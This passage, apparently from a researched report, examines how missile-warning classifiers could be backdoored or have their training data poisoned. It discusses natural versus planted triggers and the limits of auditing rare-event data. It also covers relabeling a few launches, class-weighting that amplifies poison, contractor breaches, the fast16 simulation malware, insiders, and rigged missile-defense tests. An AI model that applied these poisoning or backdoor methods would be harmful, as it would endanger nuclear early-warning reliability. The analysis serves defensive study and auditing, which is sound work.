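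The attacker also couldn't test the backdoor on the real system without risking discovery. Each update the attacker couldn't see might weaken the backdoor by an unknown amount, so even a successful early test would soon be out of date. A government could not sensibly rely on the backdoor for a first strike. The defender would still be in danger, because someone might plant a backdoor that would probably fail but could work.

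### Deliberate sabotage or an innocent failure?

A warning model could also fail in a real attack because its training didn't prepare it to recognize one. This is much more likely than a dormant backdoor, since it doesn't require an attacker, a hidden trigger or a correct prediction. In the experiments by Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, a digit classifier that nobody had tampered with or updated fell from 99% accuracy to 46% after 15 small rotations of the data.

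Even clean models can contain something very like a backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the whole picture "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts for most of the backdoor types that attackers plant. Berta and colleagues found that their clean models assigned far more unfamiliar pictures to some classes than to others.

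Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a defender cannot tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. For example, *EX-RAY* (2021) assumes that a natural trigger relies on much the same internal features the model uses to separate the two classes, while a planted one relies on different ones. Such an assumption is hard to check for a mass missile attack because nobody has real examples to show which features are natural.

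Before the attack, a sabotaged model could have as good a record as an untampered model that wasn't trained on that kind of attack. The main difference is that the saboteur chooses the sabotaged model's error, while the untampered model might still classify the attack correctly. Even after a failure, investigators might struggle to tell from the model alone whether it had been sabotaged.

Some remedies help with both problems. Developers can test the model on attack scenes from an independent simulator, built by different engineers using different estimates of foreign missiles. They can also add software that detects unfamiliar inputs and refers them to a person. That software needs its own trustworthy training set, because if it is trained on the corrupted scenes, it will treat the trigger as familiar and fail to flag it.

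Other remedies detect only sabotage and miss accidental blind spots. Berta and colleagues trained a set of reference models on trusted data and measured how much a suspect model differed from them, which often separated clean models from poisoned ones. But if the trusted data contain no realistic attack scenes, all the reference models may have the same blind spot, and an unpoisoned model with that blind spot will look normal.

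A developer who finds that a model fails on a simulated attack should fix the failure whatever its cause. If the training scenes were too few or too crude, more or better ones may solve the problem, but if someone altered them, the developer also has to find out what else that person could access.

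## Why are training data for rare events hard to audit?

A developer who suspects sabotage can check that the recordings in the training data are genuine and correctly labeled, or test the finished model on recordings of launches that the suspect could not have altered. Both checks need data from real events, but missile-warning systems have recorded an enormous number of false tracks, far fewer real launches, and no mass attacks.

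### How much does a perfect score prove?

The Space Force's study of False Track Reduction found no missed launches, but how reassuring this is depends on how many real launches the study included, which has not been published. The ratio Sodders gives for normal operations is one real event in 1,201 potential events, or about 5.4 of the 6,500 potential events a month. At that ratio, the study's 100,000 tracks would have included about 83 real events. This number is inferred, and the true one may be higher.

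Suppose the model misses a share p of real launches. The chance that it catches n launches in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) recommended it to surgeons who report that nothing has gone wrong, and considered it accurate for more than 30 cases. In the published series of keyhole operations that Eypasch examined, no patient lost a limb or died from a major blood vessel injury. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

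A perfect score on 83 launches puts the upper limit on a model's miss rate at about 3.6%, or one launch in 28. A model that missed 1% of launches would still have a 43% chance of a perfect score. To show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, the Space Force would need about 3,000 real events without a miss, which would take 46 years at 5.4 a month. A single miss would raise the requirement to about 4,700.

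The pace may be faster than that. An Air Force official said in about 2016 that the infrared satellites detected more than 300 missile events in a typical year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians* (Grim, 2025) reports a general's statement that Mission Delta 4 had tracked thousands of launches in two years, or at least 80 a month. The officials may have counted different things, and the later figure covers a period of heavy missile use in the Middle East and Ukraine.

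| Basis of the estimate | Real events a month | Time to collect 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio given by Sodders | About 5 | 46 years |
| Annual figure in Air & Space Forces Magazine | More than 25 | Less than 10 years |
| Two-year figure in Grim | At least 80 | About 3 years or less |

Even three years is a long time for a model that keeps changing because, strictly speaking, each retraining produces a new model with no track record. A 46-year test would also outlast the sensors. The Defense Support Program launched 23 satellites over 37 years, and the whole program, from first launch to retirement, lasted only ten years longer than such a test would.

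### When launches are alike, or missing

The rule of three assumes that the events are independent and representative of those the model will face. Recent launches often meet neither condition. The crews at Buckley tracked a salvo that Iran fired at an American base in Qatar in June 2025, and the drill described in the BBC's *'Sparring in space'* imitated launches from Iran and Yemen. Missiles in a salvo tend to be similar types and rise through similar weather, so a model that recognizes one will probably recognize the others. If a model always got a whole salvo right or a whole salvo wrong, 3,000 launches in 100 salvos would amount to only 100 independent tests, and the limit on the miss rate would be 3% instead of 0.1%.

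Researchers who look for signs of secret nuclear programs have the same difficulty. *Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop* (Borders, Glenski and colleagues, 2021) describes a Los Alamos National Laboratory project that tried to estimate a reactor's power level from sensors placed around it. The sensors recorded constantly, but the reactor ran at partial power on only five occasions. Because measurements from the same occasion were strongly correlated, the team trained the model on four occasions and tested it on the fifth. Even if they had tested on each of the five in turn and the model had been right every time, the result would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% on such occasions.

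The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. If ten of the 83 launches were intercontinental missiles, the exact limit for that group would be 26%. If none were, n would be zero, and even a model that missed every intercontinental missile could get a perfect score on the test. The value of n is also zero for mass attacks, and for launches with a backdoor's trigger if the test set contains no triggers. Adding a million ordinary tracks would not change the limit for either group.

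Developers could reply that they know more about missiles than the test shows. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) makes this argument with a medical example. None of 167 patients reacted badly to a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissues show up on scans, so the rule of three puts the risk at no more than 1.8%. But doctors knew that the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. The researchers used that knowledge to calculate a limit of 0.11%.

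Engineers know a lot about rocket plumes, so the same reasoning could justify more confidence that a model has no accidental flaws. It is much less persuasive for ruling out sabotage, because experience with sound models is relevant only if nobody has tampered with the new one, and that is what the audit is supposed to establish.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against treating the rule of three's upper limit as a best estimate. They describe a newborn who tested positive for a rare disorder after a screening program had recorded about 13,000 negative results. They calculated about a 2% chance that the baby had the disorder using the upper limit as the test's false-positive rate, and about a 5% chance using their best estimate of that rate. An officer who assumed the highest false-alarm rate compatible with the record would likewise underestimate the chance that a first alert of a mass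 attack was real.

A count of zero failures also depends on how thoroughly people looked for them, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out about medical studies. If a crew once dismissed a real launch, the warning archive would list it as a false alarm, and a model that also dismissed it would be scored as correct. The perfect score in the Space Force study may therefore mean only that the model dismissed no launch that people had already recognized.

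### A few bad labels among 100,000

Borders and colleagues stress that projects like the one at Los Alamos often have plenty of data but suffer from class imbalance, meaning that very few examples belong to the class that matters. With 83 real launches among 100,000 tracks, an attacker who relabeled eight launches as false would alter only 0.008% of the data but almost 10% of the launches.

An auditor could easily review the 75 tracks still labeled real but would find nothing wrong, because the eight altered tracks would be among the other 99,925. A random check of 1,000 of those would have about an 8% chance of including an altered track, and the auditor would have to check about 31,000 to raise the chance to 95%. With a list of known launches from another source, such as radar records, the auditor could search far more efficiently for launches with no matching track labeled real, but nobody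 can compile such a list for attacks that never happened.

The usual remedies for class imbalance can magnify the effect of a bad example. Developers often give rare examples more weight in training or add many slightly altered copies of them. For 83 real tracks to count as much as 99,917 false ones, each would need about 1,200 times the weight. If an attacker slipped a false track into the real class, it would get the same extra weight and could teach the model to mistake similar tracks for launches. Whether False Track Reduction uses such weights is not public.

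### Who could check a simulated attack?

An auditor can check the label on a test launch against measurements from the missile and the range, but can check the label on a simulated attack only against other people's estimates, because there are no such measurements. Borders and colleagues write that representative or large collections of data with known correct answers "simply do not exist" in the nuclear domain.

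Checking that a simulated scene fits the available measurements is a weak test of its accuracy. In another project at the workshop, researchers simulated a radioactive source moving past fixed detectors, so they knew its true path. They then tried to reconstruct the path using the detector readings alone, then with a speed limit added, and finally with the source also kept on the roads. All three reconstructions fit the readings well, but only the third was accurate. An auditor of simulated attacks would not know the true path, and several very different attack scenes might fit the sensor records of single launches equally well.

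Experts can rule out some of these scenes, but no reviewer has ever seen a mass attack, and few people understand infrared sensors, foreign missiles and machine learning well enough to judge the scenes. At five minutes a track, one person working full time would need about four years to review 100,000 tracks.

Secrecy reduces the number of reviewers further. In *FY27 National Security Space Programs*, Schiess (2026) told Congress that the Space Force was working with intelligence agencies to add enemy threat models to the simulator for its Space Flag exercises. It was also upgrading the simulator to run at the level of a Special Access Program, which restricts access more tightly than ordinary classification. This simulator trains people, but developers who used similar threat models to train software would probably face similar restrictions.

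Chinese scientists who built an AI system to tell real nuclear warheads from decoys said they could not disclose specific data because warhead designs are classified (Donlon, 2025, *China develops world's first nuclear warhead detector to identify decoys*). Outside scientists therefore can't check whether the training examples were accurate or varied enough. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to poison the data, but it gives less protection against an insider who already has access. It also leaves fewer colleagues who could notice what the insider has changed.

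Software could do some of the reviewing by flagging examples that look unlike the rest, but real launches also look unlike the rest. If a filter flags the most unusual 1% of 100,000 tracks, most of the 83 launches could easily be among those 1,000, along with sensor faults and any crude poison. If the developers delete everything the filter flags, they lose the examples they need most. They could compare launches only with other launches, but then the filter would tend to flag the first recordings of a new missile. If they exempt unusual launches from the filter, an attacker can disguise poison as an unusual launch.

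### The case for synthetic data and against it

SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, lists a lack of good data among the obstacles to using AI in the nuclear domain. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, expects a system trained on other kinds of crisis to be more likely to miss or misread signals in a nuclear one. Developers could try to fill this gap with synthetic data. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations institute for disarmament research, considers such data especially promising for the military, where demand for AI is growing faster than the supply of good data, but warns that they can worsen the problems they are meant to solve.

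In *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, a paper about AI in military command, Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) call synthetic data "the only realistic method" of training a model for a future major war, because no data from such a war exist and data from past wars may not help. But they argue that whoever makes the data will build in their own military's beliefs about how the enemy will fight. A highly detailed simulation is hard to validate and prepares the model for a narrow set of scenarios, while a more abstract one depends even more on its makers' beliefs.

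These beliefs matter because a classifier normally assigns a new event to whichever of its categories fits best, even if the event resembles nothing in its training data. If an enemy does something the model's designers never imagined, the model will probably label it as something familiar, possibly with high confidence.

Messmer recounts that in 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the alert partly because he assumed a real American attack would involve more than five. A model trained only on simulated attacks with hundreds of missiles could learn the same assumption. That assumption helped Petrov reach the right answer, but an enemy could exploit it in a model by beginning an attack with only a handful of missiles.

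The seriousness of the objection depends on what the model has to judge. Physics limits how a rocket plume can look, so engineers can simulate an unfamiliar missile without guessing everything. Borders and colleagues describe a project in which researchers used a physics model to generate infrared signals from different materials, then trained a network to tell whether two signals came from the same material. The network did about as well on new materials as on those in its training data. No comparable law determines how many missiles a government would fire, at which targets or in what order. Simpson and colleagues therefore favor using AI for narrower tasks such as interpreting sensor data, where people can add context before anyone makes a decision.

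A model trained without simulated attacks would still depend on assumptions, because it would classify a mass attack based on whichever peacetime events the attack most resembled. The assumptions in a simulator are at least written down, so a reviewer with access can change the number of missiles or the order of launches and see whether the model's output changes.

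## Could an intruder reach the training data through defense contractors?

An attacker would need access to a warning model's training data to poison it, and past breaches suggest this is possible. Foreign hackers have repeatedly broken into American defense contractors and copied information about missile defenses and sensors. But changing data to useful effect without anyone noticing is much harder than copying it, and there is no public case of an intruder altering a military model's training data. The closest precedent is malware from about 2005, apparently built to falsify simulations of nuclear explosions.

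### Who holds the data?

The training data for one warning model can pass through several contractors, test ranges, intelligence agencies and the military school that develops ASSET. An intruder could start with whichever of these has the weakest security.

Recordings from warning satellites are probably on classified networks, which have no direct connection to the internet. In 2008, though, an infected flash drive carried malware onto classified networks of the US military command for the Middle East. Developers also deliberately move software and data from unclassified networks to classified ones. Hershkovitz argues that an attacker can influence a classified model without breaching a classified network, because defense agencies often adapt publicly available models. In missile warning, an attacker might tamper with simulator code or background images on an unclassified network before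 developers copy them to a classified one.

### What have intruders taken?

In May 2013 the Washington Post published a list of more than two dozen weapon systems whose designs hackers had compromised. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, had compiled it. The list included three missile-defense systems: the PAC-3 version of Patriot, the Army's THAAD and the Navy's Aegis. The board did not name a culprit, but officials told the newspaper that most of the breaches were part of a Chinese campaign. The list did not show how long the hackers had access, or whether they got in through the government or its contractors.

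In June 2018, the Washington Post reported that Chinese government hackers had stolen 614 gigabytes from a Navy contractor that January and February, including plans for a submarine-launched missile, signals and sensor data, and an electronic warfare library. The contractor had kept this material on an unclassified network. This is one of the known thefts most relevant to training data, because developers can use recorded signals to train classifiers.

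In February 2022 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that Russian state hackers had been targeting contractors with security clearances since at least January 2020. The contractors worked in areas that included missile development, surveillance and data analytics. The hackers kept access to some networks for at least six months and repeatedly took emails and documents. The material was unclassified, though some was subject to export controls.

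That October, the same three agencies described an intrusion at one defense company. Several hacking groups had probably been in its network, and some had gained access as early as January 2021, about a year before CISA finished its response. The agencies did not attribute the intrusion to any country.

A Kansas City plant that Honeywell runs for the government makes most of the nonnuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. In October 2025, the security news site CSO Online reported that foreign hackers had entered the plant through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software. What they took, if anything, is not public, and accounts differ on whether they were Chinese or Russian.

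### What did the inspector general find?

The Pentagon's inspector general published two audits in 2018 on the protection of technical information about missile defense, a category that includes algorithms and source code. *Logical and Physical Access Controls at Missile Defense Agency Contractor Locations* (March 2018) is based on visits to seven contractors. *Security Controls at DoD Facilities for Protecting Ballistic Missile Defense System Technical Information* (December 2018) is based on visits to five of the 104 Defense Department sites that held such information. One of the five did modeling and simulation, which could produce synthetic training data.

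The auditors found weaknesses everywhere they went. The table shows the ones that matter most for tampering.

| Weakness | Contractors, unclassified networks (of 7) | Defense Department sites, classified networks (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Some users could log in without a second proof of identity | 5 | 3 |
| Administrators did not consistently fix known software flaws | 7 | 3 |
| Poor control of removable media, such as flash drives | 5 | 3 |
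| Access not properly limited or justified | 5 | 5 |
| Activity logs not kept and reviewed | 4 | Not listed |
| No intrusion detection | Not listed | 1 |

At one of the government sites, 34 people were still logging in without an access card long after the 14 business days allowed for new users, some of them for up to seven years. Another site had not fixed a software flaw first identified in 1990.

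The DoD Inspector General was mainly worried about theft, which could help an enemy get past American defenses. But the same weaknesses would help someone who wanted to change data. People with more access than their jobs require may be able to edit files they only need to read. If a contractor keeps no activity logs, investigators may never find out who changed a file or when. The December audit also warned that unlocked server racks could let insiders tamper with the machines.

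These findings are eight years old, and the auditors did not choose the sites at random. They examined missile defense rather than missile warning, and reported weak security but not tampering. The Missile Defense Agency's response to the March audit is harder to dismiss. Its director denied that the agency had contributed to the contractors' failings, and rejected recommendations to oversee the contractors' compliance and write financial penalties into their contracts.

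### What does contractor certification require?

The Pentagon's main program for improving contractors' security is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It took effect on November 10, 2025, and makes contractors show that they meet a set of security requirements before they can win certain contracts. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, describes three levels:

- Level 1 has 15 basic controls, and contractors assess themselves.
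- Level 2 covers contractors that handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. It has 110 requirements, from a standard called NIST SP 800-171. Depending on the contract, either the contractor or an accredited outside company does the assessment.
- Level 3 adds 24 requirements meant to stop more capable attackers, and government assessors check compliance.

The Pentagon expects less than 1% of CMMC requirements to be at Level 3 and 36% at Level 2, according to Fenwick's *A Contractor's Primer on New DoD Cybersecurity Certification Requirements*. The first year of the program's phase-in relied on self-assessment, and outside assessments were due to start on November 10, 2026, according to SecurityWeek. Level 3 certification follows in the third year, and all contracts are to include CMMC requirements in the fourth, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig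 (2025). Many contractors may therefore still be assessing their own security in late 2026.

CMMC's main purpose is to keep information confidential. The DoD Inspector General describes NIST SP 800-171, the standard behind Level 2, as a way to protect the confidentiality of sensitive information on contractors' systems. Many of the standard's requirements also make tampering harder, because they help keep hackers from logging in. But a contractor could pass a Level 2 assessment without checking whether its training data had changed. Level 3 requires contractors to verify the integrity of critical software, which might protect a simulator's code but not the examples it produces.

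The focus on secrecy also affects which data get protection. A public collection of cloud images isn't secret, so CMMC gives a contractor little reason to guard it, even if it will be used to train a warning model. CMMC also doesn't apply to classified networks, where the SBIRS archives are probably kept. The DoD Inspector General says the separate rules for those networks are meant to prevent unauthorized disclosure. Provenance rules, which would require a record of where data came from, address tampering more directly.

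### From stealing data to changing them

A hacker who can copy a file may not have permission to change it, but getting that permission is not unusual. Ransomware gangs do it routinely, since encrypting a file means rewriting it. Those gangs want their victims to notice, but someone poisoning a warning model would need the change to go unnoticed until the developers had trained on the altered file. Even an unnoticed change could fail if the developers used a different copy, restored a backup, or had already finished training.

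The intruder would also need to know which files the model learns from, how other software processes them and which changes would produce the intended error. The hand-movement attack by Bi and colleagues succeeded much less often without such knowledge. Theft can provide it, so a theft that looks like ordinary espionage could be preparation for tampering. A hacker who stays in a network for a year has time to read the design documents and wait for the next retraining.

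Suppose intruders who steal data have a one-in-four chance each of getting permission to change the right files, knowing what to change, and going unnoticed. If these chances are independent, only one such intrusion in 64 could lead to successful poisoning. The numbers are invented, but they show why a long list of thefts doesn't imply a similar number of opportunities to poison a model. The same calculation would greatly understate the risk from an engineer who assembles the training data, because that person may already have the permission, the knowledge, and a way to go unnoticed.

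State hackers have overcome similar obstacles when tampering with software. Russian intelligence broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose network-management software many federal agencies used, and hid a backdoor in updates that the company sent out from March 2020. About 18,000 customers downloaded them, and the operation became public only in December. The hackers altered program code, which they could test in advance, so the attack is weak evidence that they could have poisoned a dataset. It is better evidence of a risk to simulators, which are also programs that suppliers update and distribute.

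#### A simulator that gave false answers

The malware fast16 is the closest known precedent for corrupting simulated data about a nuclear event. SentinelLABS's *fast16*, the first public analysis, dates the malware's core components to 2005, about five years before the discovery of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Fast16 altered high-precision calculation software as it ran, so that it gave wrong results. It could also spread through a network, apparently so that an engineer who repeated a calculation on any other computer in the facility would get the same wrong answer.

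*Fast16*, by the security company Symantec, identifies the malware's likely targets. The malware looked for simulations of high explosives in two engineering programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, and interfered only when the density of the simulated material rose above 30 grams per cubic centimeter. Uranium metal normally has a density of about 19 and, according to *Fast16*, can reach 30 only under the shock compression of an implosion bomb. Simulations of ordinary explosions would therefore have come out correctly. The density threshold worked like a backdoor's trigger, and ordinary tests of the software would be unlikely to reach it.

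The malware contained modifications for up to ten versions of the software, which suggests that its makers followed the target's upgrades for some time. In *Fast16 Malware*, Schneier (2026) writes that a state almost certainly made it, probably the United States, and that it was used against Iran. Fountain (2026), in *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program*, is more cautious and writes that its likely purpose was to slow Iran's nuclear program.

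The code's purpose is much clearer than its effect, since there is no public evidence that it changed the result of a real weapons simulation or delayed a weapons program. It was also meant to mislead engineers, not to train a model. But if Symantec is right about the target, a government put years of work into trying to corrupt another country's nuclear simulations. Similar code in a warning simulator could falsify only the scenes of a mass attack and leave the rest accurate.

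### Insiders and labeling companies

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Conti, a US Army lawyer, discusses how the United States could poison its adversaries' models. Conti argues that human agents may be a better way to deliver poisoned data than hacking, and suggests placing them in foreign laboratories, contractors or data stores. An AI engineer secretly working for the United States would have the best chance of success, but would be the hardest and riskiest to arrange.

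An insider has already stolen missile-warning technology. In July 2025 Chenguang Gong, an engineer who had worked for a few months in 2023 at a research company in the Los Angeles area, pleaded guilty to stealing its trade secrets. The Justice Department said that Gong had copied more than 3,600 files, but it did not accuse Gong of altering anything. Some of the files contained designs for infrared sensors that detect nuclear missile launches from space.

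The best evidence that an insider can falsify a contractor's data for years comes from a steel foundry in Tacoma, Washington. Its head metallurgist, Elaine Thomas, admitted falsifying strength and toughness tests on steel for Navy submarines. According to prosecutors, this went on from 1985 to 2017 and affected at least 240 batches, about half of the steel the foundry made for the Navy. It ended after a metallurgist being trained to replace Thomas noticed suspicious results. Thomas was not working for a foreign government, and she only had to turn failing results into passing ones, which is much simpler than planting a backdoor.

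Companies that label training data have permission to change part of it. Hershkovitz lists crowdsourced labeling as one way an attacker could get in. Defense agencies also buy labeling on a large scale. In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, announced plans for a labeling contract worth about $700 million. No public evidence suggests that outside companies label missile tracks, and most of those labels probably come from operators, analysts and test plans. If a company did label them, one dishonest employee could do a lot of damage by changing a few labels, and each change would look like an honest mistake. Having two people label every track independently would catch most of these changes, unless both were following the same false instructions.

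### Is corrupting data becoming a military strategy?

*The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that as militaries rely more on AI to analyze large amounts of data, corrupting that data becomes a possible strategy. Its examples are the Maven Smart System, which the US military has used for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, and similar systems in Russia, China and Israel. This reliance on AI makes military data a more valuable target, but it isn't evidence that anyone has poisoned a military model.

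Hershkovitz goes further and writes that data poisoning is no longer hypothetical. The memorandum's four main cases are a mixed bag:

- In 2016 users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay quickly taught it to post abuse.
- In 2023 researchers showed how an attacker could slip content into Wikipedia and LAION, two sources that AI developers commonly use for training.
- The Pravda Network, a group of websites linked to Russia, has published material that language models may absorb.
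- A 2018 study showed that altered data could mislead models that recommend doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

Two of these were research demonstrations, only the Pravda Network involves a state, and none of the targets was a military system.

Hershkovitz also warns that a poisoned satellite classifier could go unchecked for months because its reports from space are hard to verify. This is less of a problem for missile warning than for other satellite work, because radar can confirm many launches and missiles leave plenty of evidence where they land, but it remains a serious problem for mass attacks.

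Chinese military writing is better evidence of intent. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a doctrine of attacking an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power together. A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers lists data pollution and backdoors among its methods of attack. But the exercises that Defense One describes mostly involve deceiving battlefield sensors, and none involved tampering with training data. In one exercise, decoy guns and false signals drew an opponent's fire and revealed where it was shooting from, and more than half of the opponent's artillery units were then judged destroyed.

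American officers have discussed offensive poisoning too. Conti argues that the president could lawfully approve it as covert action, with notice to Congress, but offers this as a personal opinion and gives no example of such an operation. White (2026), in *Year Ahead 2026*, notes that data poisoning would happen mostly in peacetime, while the law of armed conflict applies only once a conflict exists. Other law might cover some cases, but White expects much of this activity would go unregulated.

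A government that would benefit from making an enemy's drones misidentify tanks might still leave the enemy's nuclear warning system alone, because a false report of incoming missiles could provoke a nuclear strike against it. Hiding real launches would mainly help a government that planned to strike first, and even that government could not count on the backdoor working. Conti recommends triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations, to limit unintended harm. That may be hard, since the backdoors that Berta and colleagues planted often responded to things other than their intended triggers.

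## What do past missile-defense tests and warning exercises show about misleading data?

Training data can mislead a model even if no intruder has altered them. American missile-defense programs have repeatedly produced test data that made a task look easier than it was, usually because engineers wanted the test to work. In the 1980s the Defense Department planned to fake a successful interception, and in 1979 a simulated attack got into the live warning system by mistake. None of these cases involved enemy tampering or machine learning, but they are precedents for the kind of bad data a model could learn from.

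Most of these tests and exercises concern interceptors. An interceptor's sensor has to pick out a warhead among other objects in space, while a warning satellite looks for a launch. But developers of both systems depend on measurements of targets that their own side built or staged.

### The Homing Overlay Experiment

The Homing Overlay Experiment was an Army project to destroy a ballistic missile warhead by colliding with it. Earlier interceptors carried nuclear explosives because they couldn't get close enough to destroy a warhead without them. In four tests in 1983 and 1984, the Army launched a target from California and an interceptor from Kwajalein, in the Pacific, that used an infrared sensor to look for the target. The first three attempts failed, but the fourth, on June 10, 1984, succeeded at a combined speed of more than four miles a second, according to The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay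 Experiment* (2007), an article by the Army's missile-defense historians.

Nine years later, former Reagan administration officials told the New York Times that the project had included a program of deception. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, scientists who had worked on the project said the fourth test was rigged to protect the missile-defense budget. They suspected a radio beacon on the target had guided the interceptor. Senator David Pryor asked GAO to investigate.

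GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed that a deception plan had existed but rejected the charge about the fourth test. The plan was to make near misses look like hits, so that the Soviet Union would overestimate American missile defenses. According to the European Stars and Stripes' *Star wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive soviets* (1994), the team put explosives on the target to blow it up even if the interceptor missed, but the early interceptors missed by too much to fool anyone. GAO found that the Defense Department dropped the plan before the third test, although some of the equipment stayed on the target.

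GAO concluded that the interceptor did hit and destroy the target in the fourth test. The interceptor's own infrared sensor had guided it. The target carried a beacon that helped ground crews follow the flight, but the interceptor had no receiver for its signal.

However, the team had heated the target to make it easier to see in infrared, according to Salon (2001). GAO considered this reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would work. It also found that the Defense Department had not told Congress about the heating or the deception plan. Pryor remained convinced that the heating was part of a pattern of deception.

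GAO found that the hit was real, but the recordings could still have made bad training data. Spencer, Walter and colleagues, who wrote the GAO report, say the experiment was meant to hit a target representative of Soviet reentry vehicles, which carry warheads back into the atmosphere. A model trained on the enhanced target would have learned that warheads are brighter than they really are, and might have ignored a dimmer one. The labels would have been correct, as in clean-label poisoning, so to spot the problem an auditor would have needed to know how the team had prepared the target.

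If the deception plan had worked, it would have corrupted the labels instead. A model trained to judge whether an interceptor had destroyed its target would have learned from an explosion wrongly recorded as a hit. Soviet analysts could have added the same false example to their own archives without anyone breaking into them. Of these cases, this one comes closest to poisoning an adversary's data, although the plan targeted human analysts and never produced a convincing fake.

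### IFT-1A and the dispute over TRW's software

In June 1997, the Defense Department flew an infrared sensor made by Boeing past a mock warhead and several decoys in space. The test, called Integrated Flight Test 1A (IFT-1A), was not meant to hit anything. Afterward, Boeing's subcontractor TRW ran its software on the recordings and reported that the software had picked out the warhead.

TRW's engineers ran about 1,000 simulations to predict how each object would look at each moment of the flight, and called the results reference data. The software measured features of each object's infrared signal, compared them with the reference data, and ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. Although the software did not learn from examples, the reference data did much the same job as a classifier's training data.

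#### The allegations

Nira Schwartz, an engineer TRW hired in 1995, tested a planned addition to the software, the Extended Kalman Filter Feature Extractor, which was supposed to extract more features from each signal. In February 1996 she reported that it couldn't do so for various objects an enemy might deploy, and demanded that TRW inform the Defense Department. TRW fired her the next month. She sued under the False Claims Act, which lets individuals sue on the government's behalf, and later added the allegation that TRW had misrepresented the results of IFT-1A.

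Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), heard about the lawsuit and analyzed the test himself. In May 2000 he wrote to the White House that the sensor could not have told the warhead from the decoys. He accused the program office and its contractors of tampering with the data and analysis to hide this, and said the office had then cut the number of decoys in later tests for the same reason.

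GAO released two reports on the allegations on February 28, 2002. *Missile Defense* (2002) covered Schwartz's allegations, and a companion report for Representative Edward Markey covered Postol's.

#### Which data did TRW use?

According to GAO, TRW based its claim of success on about one-third of the signals that the sensor collected. Boeing reported that the sensor collected signals for about 54 seconds. In Postol's slides, *Cooling Failure Issues* (2002), the part that TRW analyzed appears to run from 33 to 16 seconds before the sensor passed the targets. Those 17 seconds are about one-third of the 54, which is consistent with GAO's figure.

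The contractors said they had left out the early signals because the sensor's temperature was fluctuating, which interrupted the signals and would have made the software drop its tracks and start again. The reasons for leaving out the final seconds are less clear. Reviewers said that TRW stopped using the signals when objects began to leave the sensor's view, but GAO found that TRW had also left out several seconds before that point. Boeing told GAO that the images had begun to streak as the sensor flew past the objects, which wouldn't happen to an interceptor heading straight for its target. GAO could not confirm that TRW had used all the signals without streaks.

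These seconds matter because one decoy started to look more like the warhead near the end. In April 1998 the contractors submitted an analysis that included a few more seconds. The decoy's rank rose, but the warhead still ranked first. GAO couldn't determine whether another object would have ranked above the warhead if the analysis had included the signals that were still missing.

The contractors also gave the software help it would not have had in combat. The sensor produced more than 200 times as many false detections as Boeing's requirement allowed, mostly because of a noisy power supply. These might have overwhelmed automatic tracking software, but that software wasn't ready yet, so a Boeing engineer tracked the objects by hand. TRW's software then had to rank only the objects that the engineer had already found.

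After noticing the decoy's rise, TRW changed the model that generated the reference data. With the new reference data, the software gave the warhead more weight and selected it. Engineers should correct a simulator when a flight contradicts it, but that same flight can't then be independent evidence that the correction works, just as a test set is no longer a fair test once developers have tuned a model on it.

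#### What the reviewers found

The program office had two outside groups examine the software. The first, Nichols Research, was a contractor that already helped the office oversee the interceptor work, and a Defense Department investigator doubted its objectivity. The office then turned to the Phase One Engineering Team, an existing advisory group, which assigned five scientists from three federally funded research centers.

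| Reviewer | What it tested | What came from the contractors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nichols Research, 1997 | TRW's actual code, on 48 simulated scenarios | The code and 13 of the scenarios | Met the requirement in 45 scenarios |
| Phase One Engineering Team, 1999 | Its own version of the main functions, on about a third of the IFT-1A signals | The processed signals and 200 of TRW's simulations | Much the same result as TRW's |
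| GAO, 2002 | No test of the software; reviewed documents and interviewed those involved | Test reports and explanations | Neither review had proved or disproved TRW's claim |

Nichols gave the software perfect information about how each simulated object would look, and tested it against decoys simpler than those in IFT-1A. Nichols had the raw signals from the flight but never ran the software on them, citing limited resources. Its engineers told GAO that doing so would have taken two weeks once they had some missing information.

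The Phase One team used data from the flight only after Boeing and TRW had processed them. A team member defended this by saying that Schwartz had not accused the contractors of tampering with the raw data. Postol made that accusation 16 months after the team's report. Because the team started from the signals TRW had selected, its agreement with TRW is good evidence that TRW calculated its results correctly from those signals, but poor evidence that it selected them fairly.

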